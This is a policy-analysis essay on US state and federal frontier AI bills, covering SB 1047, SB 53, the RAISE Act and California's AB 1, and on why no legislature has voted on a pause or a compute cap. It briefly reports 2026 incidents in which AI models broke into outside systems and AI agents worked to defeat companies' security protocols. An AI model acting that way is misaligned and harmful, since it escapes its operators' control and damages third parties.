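The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. Passage required at least 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill.

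Some of SB 1047's rules applied before training began. A developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the model's training and turning off every copy under its control, and had to set out when it would do so. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer's training run.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it except to train and evaluate it. On a plain reading, this would have stopped a company from using an unreasonably dangerous model to build its successor, which makes the bill a partial forerunner of the 2026 bills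 on recursive self-improvement.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI, whose final report of June 2025 dealt with transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, added transparency rules to SB 53 in July. The new bill had no shutdown duty and no ban on dangerous releases. By September, the legislature had weakened it further to answer opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments:

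- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- made companies' risk assessments for internal models confidential

SB 53 changed so much that its vote counts apply to different versions of the bill. The Senate voted 37–0 on 28 May 2025, according to Plural's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), before Wiener added the transparency rules. The Assembly committee voted 10–0 before the cuts in the list above. The Senate vote to cite as support for the law as it stands is the 29–8 vote on the final text on 13 September, recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

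The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for training and evaluation. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

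Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace the bill's text with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in its next session. The legislature passed this "chapter amendment", as it is known in New York, in early 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

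The amendment repealed the original rules, including the ban on dangerous deployment and the power to seek injunctions against it. It cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. It also narrowed the meaning of "deploy" to giving outsiders access to a model, so a company's internal use no longer counted. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The final law also has the disclosure statement and the new office, neither of which California has.

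New York's ban may briefly have been in force. The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, which was 19 March 2026 counting from 19 December. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later.

### How much the votes reveal about legislators' preferences

The original RAISE Act, like SB 1047, contained a conditional limit, so the votes for it also meet the broad test. Majorities in two state legislatures supported letting a court block a dangerous model, which shows that legislators have sometimes wanted more than disclosure. In both states, the limit was removed after the governor objected.

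Those votes are weaker evidence than they look. Members voted on whole bills, so someone who liked SB 1047's whistleblower protections or its plan for a public computing cluster may have accepted the rest. Some members may also have felt safer voting for the bill because they expected the governor to veto or soften it. New York legislators then voted for the amendment that removed the limit they had passed. They may have preferred the milder law or thought it was the only one they could get.

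The votes for the disclosure laws have a similar problem, because a vote shows a preference only between the options on offer. When California senators voted on the final SB 53, they could pass it or have no frontier AI law that year. A senator who wanted to cap training had good reason to vote yes, because disclosure was better than nothing. The eight who voted no could have found the bill too strict or too weak. The result shows that 29 senators preferred disclosure to no law, but not how many preferred it to a cap.

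The similarity between the three laws is also less impressive than it looks, because the legislatures did not reach the same answer independently. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Hochul used it to rewrite the RAISE Act, and Illinois legislators modelled their bill on both.

The sponsors' choices are better evidence for the view, because a legislator who drafts a bill can propose anything, while other members mostly vote on what reaches them. Wiener and the New York sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, wanted stronger regulation than their governors would accept. Yet even the strongest of their bills that passed contained no pause, compute cap or training licence, and exempted training from the ban on dangerous use. They either did not want a direct limit in 2024 and 2025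 or thought it had no chance.

The strongest support for this view comes from Illinois. Its legislators were not replacing a vetoed bill, and Governor JB Pritzker was willing to sign one that went beyond California's. They used that freedom to add audits. Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, confirms that the House vote was unanimous, which suggests that audits were not close to the limit of what members would accept. But no Illinois legislator is known to have had the chance to vote for anything stronger, and their votes on the bill cannot explain why the alternatives never reached the floor.

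## The view that a missing vote shows who controls the agenda

The votes for disclosure laws show how legislators acted on bills that reached them. Another explanation for the missing vote is that legislative leaders kept a pause or a compute cap from reaching a vote. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators and 535 members of Congress, but in most chambers a few leaders and committee chairs set the schedule, a power political scientists call *agenda control*. If they never let a pause or a cap come up, the missing vote shows what those leaders want but is little evidence of what other legislators want.

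### Keeping a question off the agenda

"Two Faces of Power", a 1962 paper by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, criticized how their colleagues measured power. The usual method was to list disputed decisions, such as a city's redevelopment plans, and see who got their way. Bachrach and Baratz objected that powerful people may have shaped the list by confining debate to subjects that were safe for them, so that they never had to win a vote on the others.

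A missing vote is not enough to show that someone controls the agenda. No legislature has voted to ban bicycles, for example, and hidden power is not the reason. Bachrach and Baratz later accepted in *Power and Poverty* (1970) that where there is no conflict, open or concealed, an observer should presume that people agree. Showing agenda control therefore requires finding somebody who wanted a decision and an obstacle that stopped them.

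Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins developed a narrower theory that is easier to measure. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), they argue that the majority party in the House of Representatives works like a cartel. Its members give their leaders control of the schedule, and the leaders keep bills off the floor when most of the party opposes them. Cox and McCubbins call it a "roll" when most of a party votes against a bill that passes. They found that this almost never happens to the majority party but often happens to the minority party.

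Keith Krehbiel, the best-known critic of the theory, replied that a model with no party control can produce a similar pattern. The majority party has more members near the middle of the chamber, so it loses less often even without controlling the agenda. Low roll rates are therefore consistent with the cartel theory but do not prove it.

### How sixty supporters can get no vote

Suppose 55 of a chamber's 100 members belong to the majority party. A bill to pause some AI training has the support of 25 majority members and 35 of the 45 minority members. It would pass 60–40, and in the US Senate 60 votes would also overcome a filibuster. But 30 majority members oppose it, so a leader who follows what the House calls the Hastert rule, scheduling only bills that most of the majority party supports, will never bring it up.

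The same leader could hold back bills with much more support, or with much less:

| Supporters in the majority party (55) | Supporters in the minority party (45) | Result if the leader allowed a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 35 | Passes 60–40 |
| 27 | 45 | Passes 72–28 |
| 10 | 20 | Fails 30–70 |
| 0 | 0 | Fails 0–100 |

In all four cases, an outsider sees only that no vote took place. Under this rule, support could be anywhere from zero to 72 when there is no vote.

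The example needs a divided majority party, and there is some evidence of division on AI. Touchberry (2026) reports in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that Democrats generally want heavier regulation than Republicans, but that lawmakers are "all over the map" even within their own parties. This concerns regulation in general, and opinion on a pause could be much more lopsided.

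In 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson resisted a House vote on a bill to release the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Representatives Thomas Massie and Ro Khanna used a discharge petition, which forces a vote once 218 members have signed. Collecting the signatures took more than two months, and the House then passed the bill 427–1 in November. That margin overstates the bill's earlier support, because President Trump dropped his opposition two days before the vote and few members wanted to be on record against it. But the episode shows that one can infer little about a bill's support from a leader's refusal to schedule a vote.

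### How unusual it is for a bill to get no vote

In recent two-year terms of Congress, fewer than one in ten bills have reached a floor vote in either chamber, and about 1–3% have become law.

A missing vote is therefore weak evidence of what members think. Suppose, for illustration, that a bill with majority support has a 30% chance of a floor vote during a term and a bill without it has a 3% chance. The chance of no vote is then 70% for the first bill and 97% for the second. Someone who initially thought a bill was 50% likely to have majority support should lower that estimate only to 42% after a term without a vote.

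Congress has had much less than a full term to consider the federal bills to limit frontier AI, and Khanna's was still only a plan at the end of September 2026. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that on 1 October Warner expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November election. That left sponsors a few days in September and the weeks between the election and the end of the term.

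State legislatures pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does, roughly a fifth on average, though the figure varies widely. In California, close to half of the bills from the 2023–24 session passed both chambers and reached the governor. If SB 27 and SB 11 get no floor vote by their deadline, the lack of a vote will be more informative than it would be in Congress.

California's leaders can also stop a bill quietly. The appropriations committee in each chamber puts costly bills on a "suspense file", and the chair later announces the decisions on hundreds of them in a single hearing. Many are rejected with no public explanation. SB 1047 passed this step in August 2024. SB 27 will probably face it too, because the state would have to pay officials to review companies' computing reports and adjust the limits.

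A few states give legislative leaders much less power to keep bills from a vote. Colorado's constitution requires committees to consider every bill on its merits, and the New Hampshire House normally votes on every bill that its committees receive. A legislator in either state who introduced a bill to pause training could expect a recorded decision. If no such vote has taken place there, the most likely reason is that nobody has proposed a pause.

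### The Senate talks in September 2026

The clearest evidence of agenda control over AI comes from the US Senate. In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft bill that would have let the government block unsafe models. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. The negotiators also disagreed about who would run the safety tests, according to Stan.

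Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In mid-September, Thune was unsure whether the joint bill would make any progress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, as not seeing "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote". Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its weekly policy lunch.

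Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for action before the election was "essentially shut". On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that no committee would act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to wait for the session after the election, and called the delay frustrating.

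Senators outside the talks tried to bypass the schedule by asking for unanimous consent. Kennedy tried this with his kill switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, and failed. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called it the latest in a series of failed attempts to advance AI legislation in Congress.

### What Warner asked for and why Cruz objected

Mark Warner had planned his own request for 24 September, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). He made it on 29 September, when, joined by Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, he asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner's press release, distributed by Targeted News Service, is a first-hand account of the request but gives only his side. The official transcript of the exchange is part of the *Congressional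 Record* for that day.

The bill would have required frontier developers to give the proposed AI Safety Board 45 days of access to each model before release, put safety plans in place and meet the board's standards. They would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security. The bill would not have capped computing power, paused any research or made companies wait for permission to train. Once the board had written its standards, they might have slowed developers down.

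Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible" and said every member Warner had spoken to, in either party, thought the Senate needed to move. Even if that is true, a senator who wants to "move" may want a very different bill. Cruz, for example, shared the concern about AI safety but thought Warner's text gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for independent judges. According to Roll Call, Cruz also wanted federal law to address the "patchwork" of state rules, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States was racing China.

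Cruz's objection blocked a faster procedure, but Thune could still have scheduled the bill in the ordinary way. However, a contested bill takes days of floor time and needs 60 votes, and the Senate was about to leave for the campaign. The exchange meets Bachrach and Baratz's condition because Warner wanted a decision and an identifiable obstacle prevented it.

### Polls and the election of Scott Wiener

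Opinion polls suggest that a vote to slow AI development would not obviously be unpopular. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In another 2025 survey, by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, 64% thought that developers should not build such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

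Someone who supports safety plans and incident reports, and would accept some delay to get them, could choose the majority answer in the Gallup survey and still oppose a pause. The institute asked about a future technology, so its survey doesn't measure how many people would stop the training runs that companies are planning now. Both surveys also predate the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI models broke into outside systems.

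Public support does not necessarily make a vote more likely. A member whose voters want slower AI, but whose party leaders or donors do not, will offend somebody by voting either way. Such members benefit when a leader keeps the bill off the floor, and may privately ask for this. In the cartel theory, this protection is part of what members receive for giving their leaders control of the schedule.

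Scott Wiener, who wrote the California AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, won former Speaker Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in the November election, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. The result is poor evidence of what voters think about AI, because Wiener also had a long record on housing and other issues. From January 2027 he will be able to introduce bills, propose amendments and sign discharge petitions, but as a new member among 435 representatives he will have almost no say over the House schedule.

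### Whether leaders were holding back a majority

Leaders often withhold a bill because they expect it to lose. A failed vote uses up floor time and can embarrass the members who supported it. In September 2026 no AI safety bill seemed to have "a critical mass of support", according to Roll Call. That would be enough to keep all of them off the floor, even if no leader was blocking a bill that a majority supported.

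The Senate talks fit this explanation better than they fit agenda control. Thune ran the Senate floor and Cruz ran the committee, so two of the three negotiators already controlled the agenda. They still couldn't produce a bill, because they had not reached agreement with Klobuchar. Republicans held 53 seats and needed at least seven votes from the other side to reach 60. Thune and Cruz did have some control over which bill the Senate considered. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing but was not part of the negotiations at that point.

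In the House, the case for agenda control is stronger. On 15 September Johnson said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" and that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. Solender reported that the Speaker had signalled no action on AI before a six-week recess. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models ten days after Johnson's remarks, which gave his argument a convenient example. Johnson may have been keeping a popular idea off the floor or speaking for most of the House, and no count of members' views shows which.

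A Senate leader sometimes wants a vote on a proposal he is sure will lose. In March 2019 the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, forced one on the Green New Deal, a climate plan backed by about a dozen Democratic senators. It failed 0–57, with almost all Democrats voting "present" in protest. Thune is not known to have tried this with Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Perhaps Republicans suspected that opposing the ban would look bad, but Sanders had proposed it only days before the Senate left Washington.

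The biggest gap in the evidence for agenda control is that nobody is known to have asked for a vote on a direct limit and been refused. Kennedy, Warner, Hawley and Blumenthal sought votes on milder bills. Sanders could have requested unanimous consent any day the Senate was in session, but news coverage up to 8 December reports no such request. A request from him would certainly have failed, but Warner's also failed, and it still made an opponent give reasons in public.

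### What cosponsor counts can show

Members of Congress can support a bill before any vote by cosponsoring it, which doesn't require a leader's approval. The number of cosponsors is therefore one of the few measures of support that agenda control does not directly affect. A high count can show that a majority supports a bill that leaders are ignoring. The Social Security Fairness Act, which raised some public employees' pensions, had more than 300 House cosponsors in 2024, yet its supporters needed a discharge petition to get a vote. The House then passed it 327–75.

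A low count of signatures is harder to interpret. Many members never sign bills they would vote for, because nobody asked them or because the subject is outside their committee work. Members of the majority party may also avoid signing a bill their leaders dislike, so agenda control can reduce the count indirectly. But signing carries little political risk compared with voting. If a sponsor has spent a year asking colleagues to sign and only a handful have, the bill probably has little support.

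Hardly any proposal to limit frontier AI has had that long. Members can't formally cosponsor the SAFE AI Act while it is a discussion draft, and Warner's bill did not yet have a number when he asked the Senate to pass it. Few members have put their names to these proposals. The superintelligence ban has Sanders and Casar, for example, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican. The lack of names could mean that most members oppose limits, or just that the proposals are only a few weeks old.

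Cosponsor counts in the next Congress will be more informative if sponsors reintroduce their bills in January 2027 and spend several months recruiting. The party of each cosponsor will matter as much as the total. In the chamber of 100, the leader would not schedule the bill even if all 60 supporters signed it, but three more signatures from the majority party would give it the backing of 28 of the party's 55 members, a majority.

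## The view that disclosure laws are a first step towards limits

Legislators may have put off considering a pause until they can enforce one. On this view, the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois are an early stage of regulation, and nobody has voted on a limit because that stage has not come yet. Votes for disclosure would then be weak evidence of how far legislators will eventually go.

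Some experts on the disclosure laws describe them as a first step. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the three laws "were always meant to lay the foundation for future efforts". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice.

### How a disclosure law could lead to a limit

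A legislature that wanted to cap AI training would have to settle several practical matters first. A disclosure law can settle some of them at little cost to companies:

1. Legislators define whom they are regulating. Once a statute defines a frontier developer, a later bill can change a number instead of reopening the whole argument.
2. An office starts to receive reports. Its staff learn how the companies work, and the state hires people who understand the technology. Michael Chen, one of the authors of *Trust but Verify*, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services.
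3. The reports build up into a record. Legislators who want a limit can cite real incidents instead of predictions.
4. Legislators amend the law. Tightening a system that companies already live with looks less radical than creating one.

This argument depends mostly on the record of incidents. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Disclosure laws let governments act early and learn in the process.

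Published safety plans can also expose gaps in the law. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. A legislator can compare that document with a competitor's and argue for minimum standards.

On signing SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but the department cannot make the changes itself. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the law as hard to update and argues that agencies under a federal law should be able to set standards themselves.

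### What AB 1 would change in SB 53

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. It would rewrite SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. In the table, the compute threshold for AB 1 comes from Mowshowitz, and the bill's other entries come from *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), by Bauer-Kahan's office.

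| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Developers with full duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside oversight | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state and embedded in large developers |
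| State's power during an incident | None to halt a model | Emergency orders to contain the incident or disclose information about it |

Changing one exponent would raise the number of covered models from three to about eighteen, going by CSIS's count from May 2026. The spending test would also cover well-funded start-ups with few sales, because they could not train one of the world's largest models without spending heavily on research. Washenko (2026) writes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that AB 1 would extend the state's rules to model development.

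Embedded evaluators could also see problems sooner than the Illinois auditors, who will visit once a year. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. According to Mowshowitz, the bill also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so companies would have to plan for the danger that SB 27 and SB 11 are meant to limit.

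AB 1 is still not a direct limit, because a company could start a training run of any size without permission. The emergency orders are a stop power that requires a finding of danger, so a vote on the bill would meet the broad test but not the narrow one. What the orders could require would depend on what it takes to "contain" an incident, which might mean shutting a model down or only cutting it off from outside networks.

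The bill has a good chance of reaching a vote. Mowshowitz reports that Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, who has the most control over the Assembly's agenda, is a co-author. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The state report behind the new bills

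AB 1 and SB 27 both draw on *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November 2026. The agency consulted the emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

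- The state should set baseline safety standards, instead of leaving companies to write their own.
- Companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

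The last of these would allow a direct limit. Less than fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, his administration was recommending a power to cap a kind of AI development. This is the best evidence so far for the view that disclosure leads to limits. The recommendation carried little political risk for Newsom, though, because Becerra will have to sign or veto the resulting bills.

It is much less clear that disclosure caused the change. Governor Newsom commissioned the report in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and to AI agents working to defeat companies' security protocols. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI and notes that the order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed.

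SB 53 does not seem to have revealed those incidents. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the law's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary reports. SB 53's first yearly public summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so legislators wrote AB 1 without it.

Legislators evidently do not need a disclosure law to want limits. Congress, a rough comparison, has no frontier disclosure law, but its members responded to the same incidents with proposals that include a licence for releasing models and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow. California legislators also passed SB 1047 before the state had any such law.

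SB 53 did help in other ways, by giving Bauer-Kahan a text to amend and an office to strengthen. The failure of its reporting rule also helped, because the incidents of summer 2026 gave legislators concrete cases to write into a broader definition.

Two other California laws could help enforce a limit. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent organizations that check AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. But legislators introduced both bills in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law, so SB 53 did not prompt them.

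### What the laws' sponsors asked of AI companies

On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of the three state laws publicly asked AI companies to slow down. They were Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California. Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Companies would negotiate the framework, and third parties could verify compliance. It would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

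The sponsors described coordinated pacing as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe", so they evidently don't think safety plans and incident reports are enough. They called their laws the strongest in the country "so far" and insisted that a voluntary framework would not replace action by governments. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office, presents the laws as a sequence in which New York built on SB 53 and Illinois then added auditors.

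But the statement also supports the opposite reading. The sponsors turned to companies because AI was likely to advance faster than "the current speed of government action". If it does, disclosure may be a first step in a process that finishes too late. None of the five announced a bill to require pacing, though as legislators they could have drafted one.

The legislative calendar partly excuses the lack of votes. California's legislature had finished passing bills for the year three days earlier, and New York's normally finishes in June. On the first day of California's next session, in December, Josh Becker introduced a bill to require pacing.

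A voluntary agreement could make such a bill easier to write, because companies would already have worked out how to measure and verify their pace. It could also give legislators a reason not to act. Speaker Johnson made that argument two weeks after the sponsors' statement, when he said companies could slow down on their own.

### How US drug law moved from labels to approval

American drug law took 56 years to go from disclosure to limits. In the 25 or so years before 1906, members of Congress introduced more than 100 food and drug bills. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about Chicago's meatpacking plants, and magazine exposés of fraudulent medicines helped end the deadlock.

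The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled products. Medicine labels had to state the amounts of certain dangerous ingredients, including morphine, cocaine and alcohol. Manufacturers did not have to test a drug before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the act did not prohibit false claims that a medicine could cure a disease, and the following year Congress banned only some of those claims.

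Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent years collecting examples of harmful products that they had no power to remove. In 1933 they turned the collection into an exhibition, which reporters named the "Chamber of Horrors", and Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 act. Disclosure is supposed to lead to limits in the same way. An agency administers a weak law, documents its gaps and helps to draft a stronger one. Four years later, however, Congress had still not passed Copeland's bill.

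In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company had not tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors tracked down about 234 of the 240 gallons made, but they could seize the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. The company would have broken no federal law if it had called the product a "solution".

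Congress then added a safety review to the pending bill and passed it in June 1938. A company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could normally start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

The requirement to prove efficacy followed a similar path. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly over prices, and proposed requiring companies to show that their drugs worked. By the summer of 1962, other senators had weakened his bill. In July, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. Congress passed a strengthened bill that October. It required companies to prove efficacy and wait for the FDA's approval, and tightened the rules for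 testing new drugs on people.

Congress voted in 1938 and 1962 in response to disasters. Labels had not revealed either danger, so disclosure in the narrow sense did little. The agency that Congress had created to enforce the labelling law mattered far more, because it had inspectors who could find the bottles and officials who knew what the law lacked. Kelsey could stop thalidomide only because Congress had created the safety review in 1938.

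California's recent history looks similar, though much faster. Incidents prompted the change, and legislators used the office and definitions they already had. But drug companies needed approval to sell a drug, not to invent one, so the closest equivalent for AI is a licence to release a model, and the history gives less reason to expect a cap on training.

### Securities law, where disclosure did not lead to limits

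Drug law is also an example people remember because it ended in strong rules. The law on selling shares to the public started with disclosure and still relies mostly on it.

In 1911 Kansas began requiring companies to get a state official's permission before selling securities, and the official could refuse if the offer seemed unfair to investors. Many other states passed similar laws. After the crash of 1929, Congress chose disclosure instead. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to publish detailed information before offering shares, but it doesn't let federal officials reject an offering for being a bad investment. Congress has since responded to scandals such as Enron's collapse by requiring more disclosure and stricter audits, but it hasn't given federal officials that power.

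The 1933 act left the state laws in place. In 1980 Massachusetts used its law to stop Apple from selling shares to the public there, because officials considered the price too high. In 1996 Congress barred states from applying such reviews to shares listed on the main national exchanges. Federal disclosure rules thus replaced many of the stricter state rules they had existed alongside for 63 years.

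Disclosure protects investors better than it protects the public from AI accidents. An investor can read the documents and decline to buy, but Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack on its systems by reading OpenAI's safety plan. This is a good reason for legislators to go beyond disclosure for AI, though they may not.

### How a weak federal law could become a ceiling

Federal pre-emption could stop the move towards limits. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock found that parts of its transparency rules came almost word for word from SB 53. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

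The draft defines development broadly, as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training and safety evaluation. SB 27's compute cap and SB 11's pause would almost certainly fall under that definition. Much of AB 1 probably would too, though emergency orders about models already in use might survive because the draft exempts rules on what happens after deployment. Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect, so California could not save a training limit by rewriting it as a condition on sales. In a 2012 case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

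Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft would turn today's minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that would let states go further.

The draft was stronger than the state laws in some respects. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes audits twice a year by federally licensed organizations, compared with one a year in Illinois. Penalties would have reached $1 million a day. Bullock thought a federal disclosure regime was worth having and would have accepted an override limited to the three existing state laws, but objected to blocking whatever states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The override was temporary,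 but Bullock feared that Congress might in effect lock in the 2026 framework indefinitely, because federal laws are so much harder to pass than state ones.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Obernolte sponsored the July version, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That aim is hard to reconcile with stricter state laws.

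Trahan's revised version removes most of the danger because, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it does not override stronger state laws. If Congress passed it, AB 1, SB 27 and SB 11 could all still take effect. But Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, and Trahan may have to make concessions on pre-emption to win Republican votes. Congress could also leave state rules alone in this law and override them in a later one, as it did with securities law.

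A weak law can prevent stronger ones, even if it doesn't override any other law, if legislators treat the subject as dealt with. Hashim (2026) makes this argument in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, about a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers in October 2026. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that passing it could forestall stronger rules while political interest is high. Congress introduced safety reviews for drugs in 1938 but didn't require proof that the drugs worked until 24 years later, after another disaster.

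## The view that legislatures are right not to cap training

Some critics think legislators should never move from requiring disclosure to capping AI training. They see no problem with the lack of a vote, because they think a cap would be a mistake even if a majority supported it.

Much of the published opposition dates from 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. That bill did not cap compute, so its opponents' statements show how they might argue against a cap, but not how they would vote on one.

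### Whether a cap would move development elsewhere

A company barred from training a model in one place can try to do so elsewhere. Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, predicted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that other states would "fill the void". It also quoted the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, which thought the bill put America's global lead in AI at risk.

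How easily companies could escape a state cap depends on what it covers. If California capped only training within its borders, a company could rent a data centre in Texas and continue there. If the cap applied to every large developer that does business in California, a company could escape only by giving up its Californian customers and probably its offices there too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, which gives California more leverage than any other state. Irene Liu, who runs Stanford Law School's AI Initiative, told The San Francisco Focal that having these companies nearby is one reason California feels the need to regulate them.

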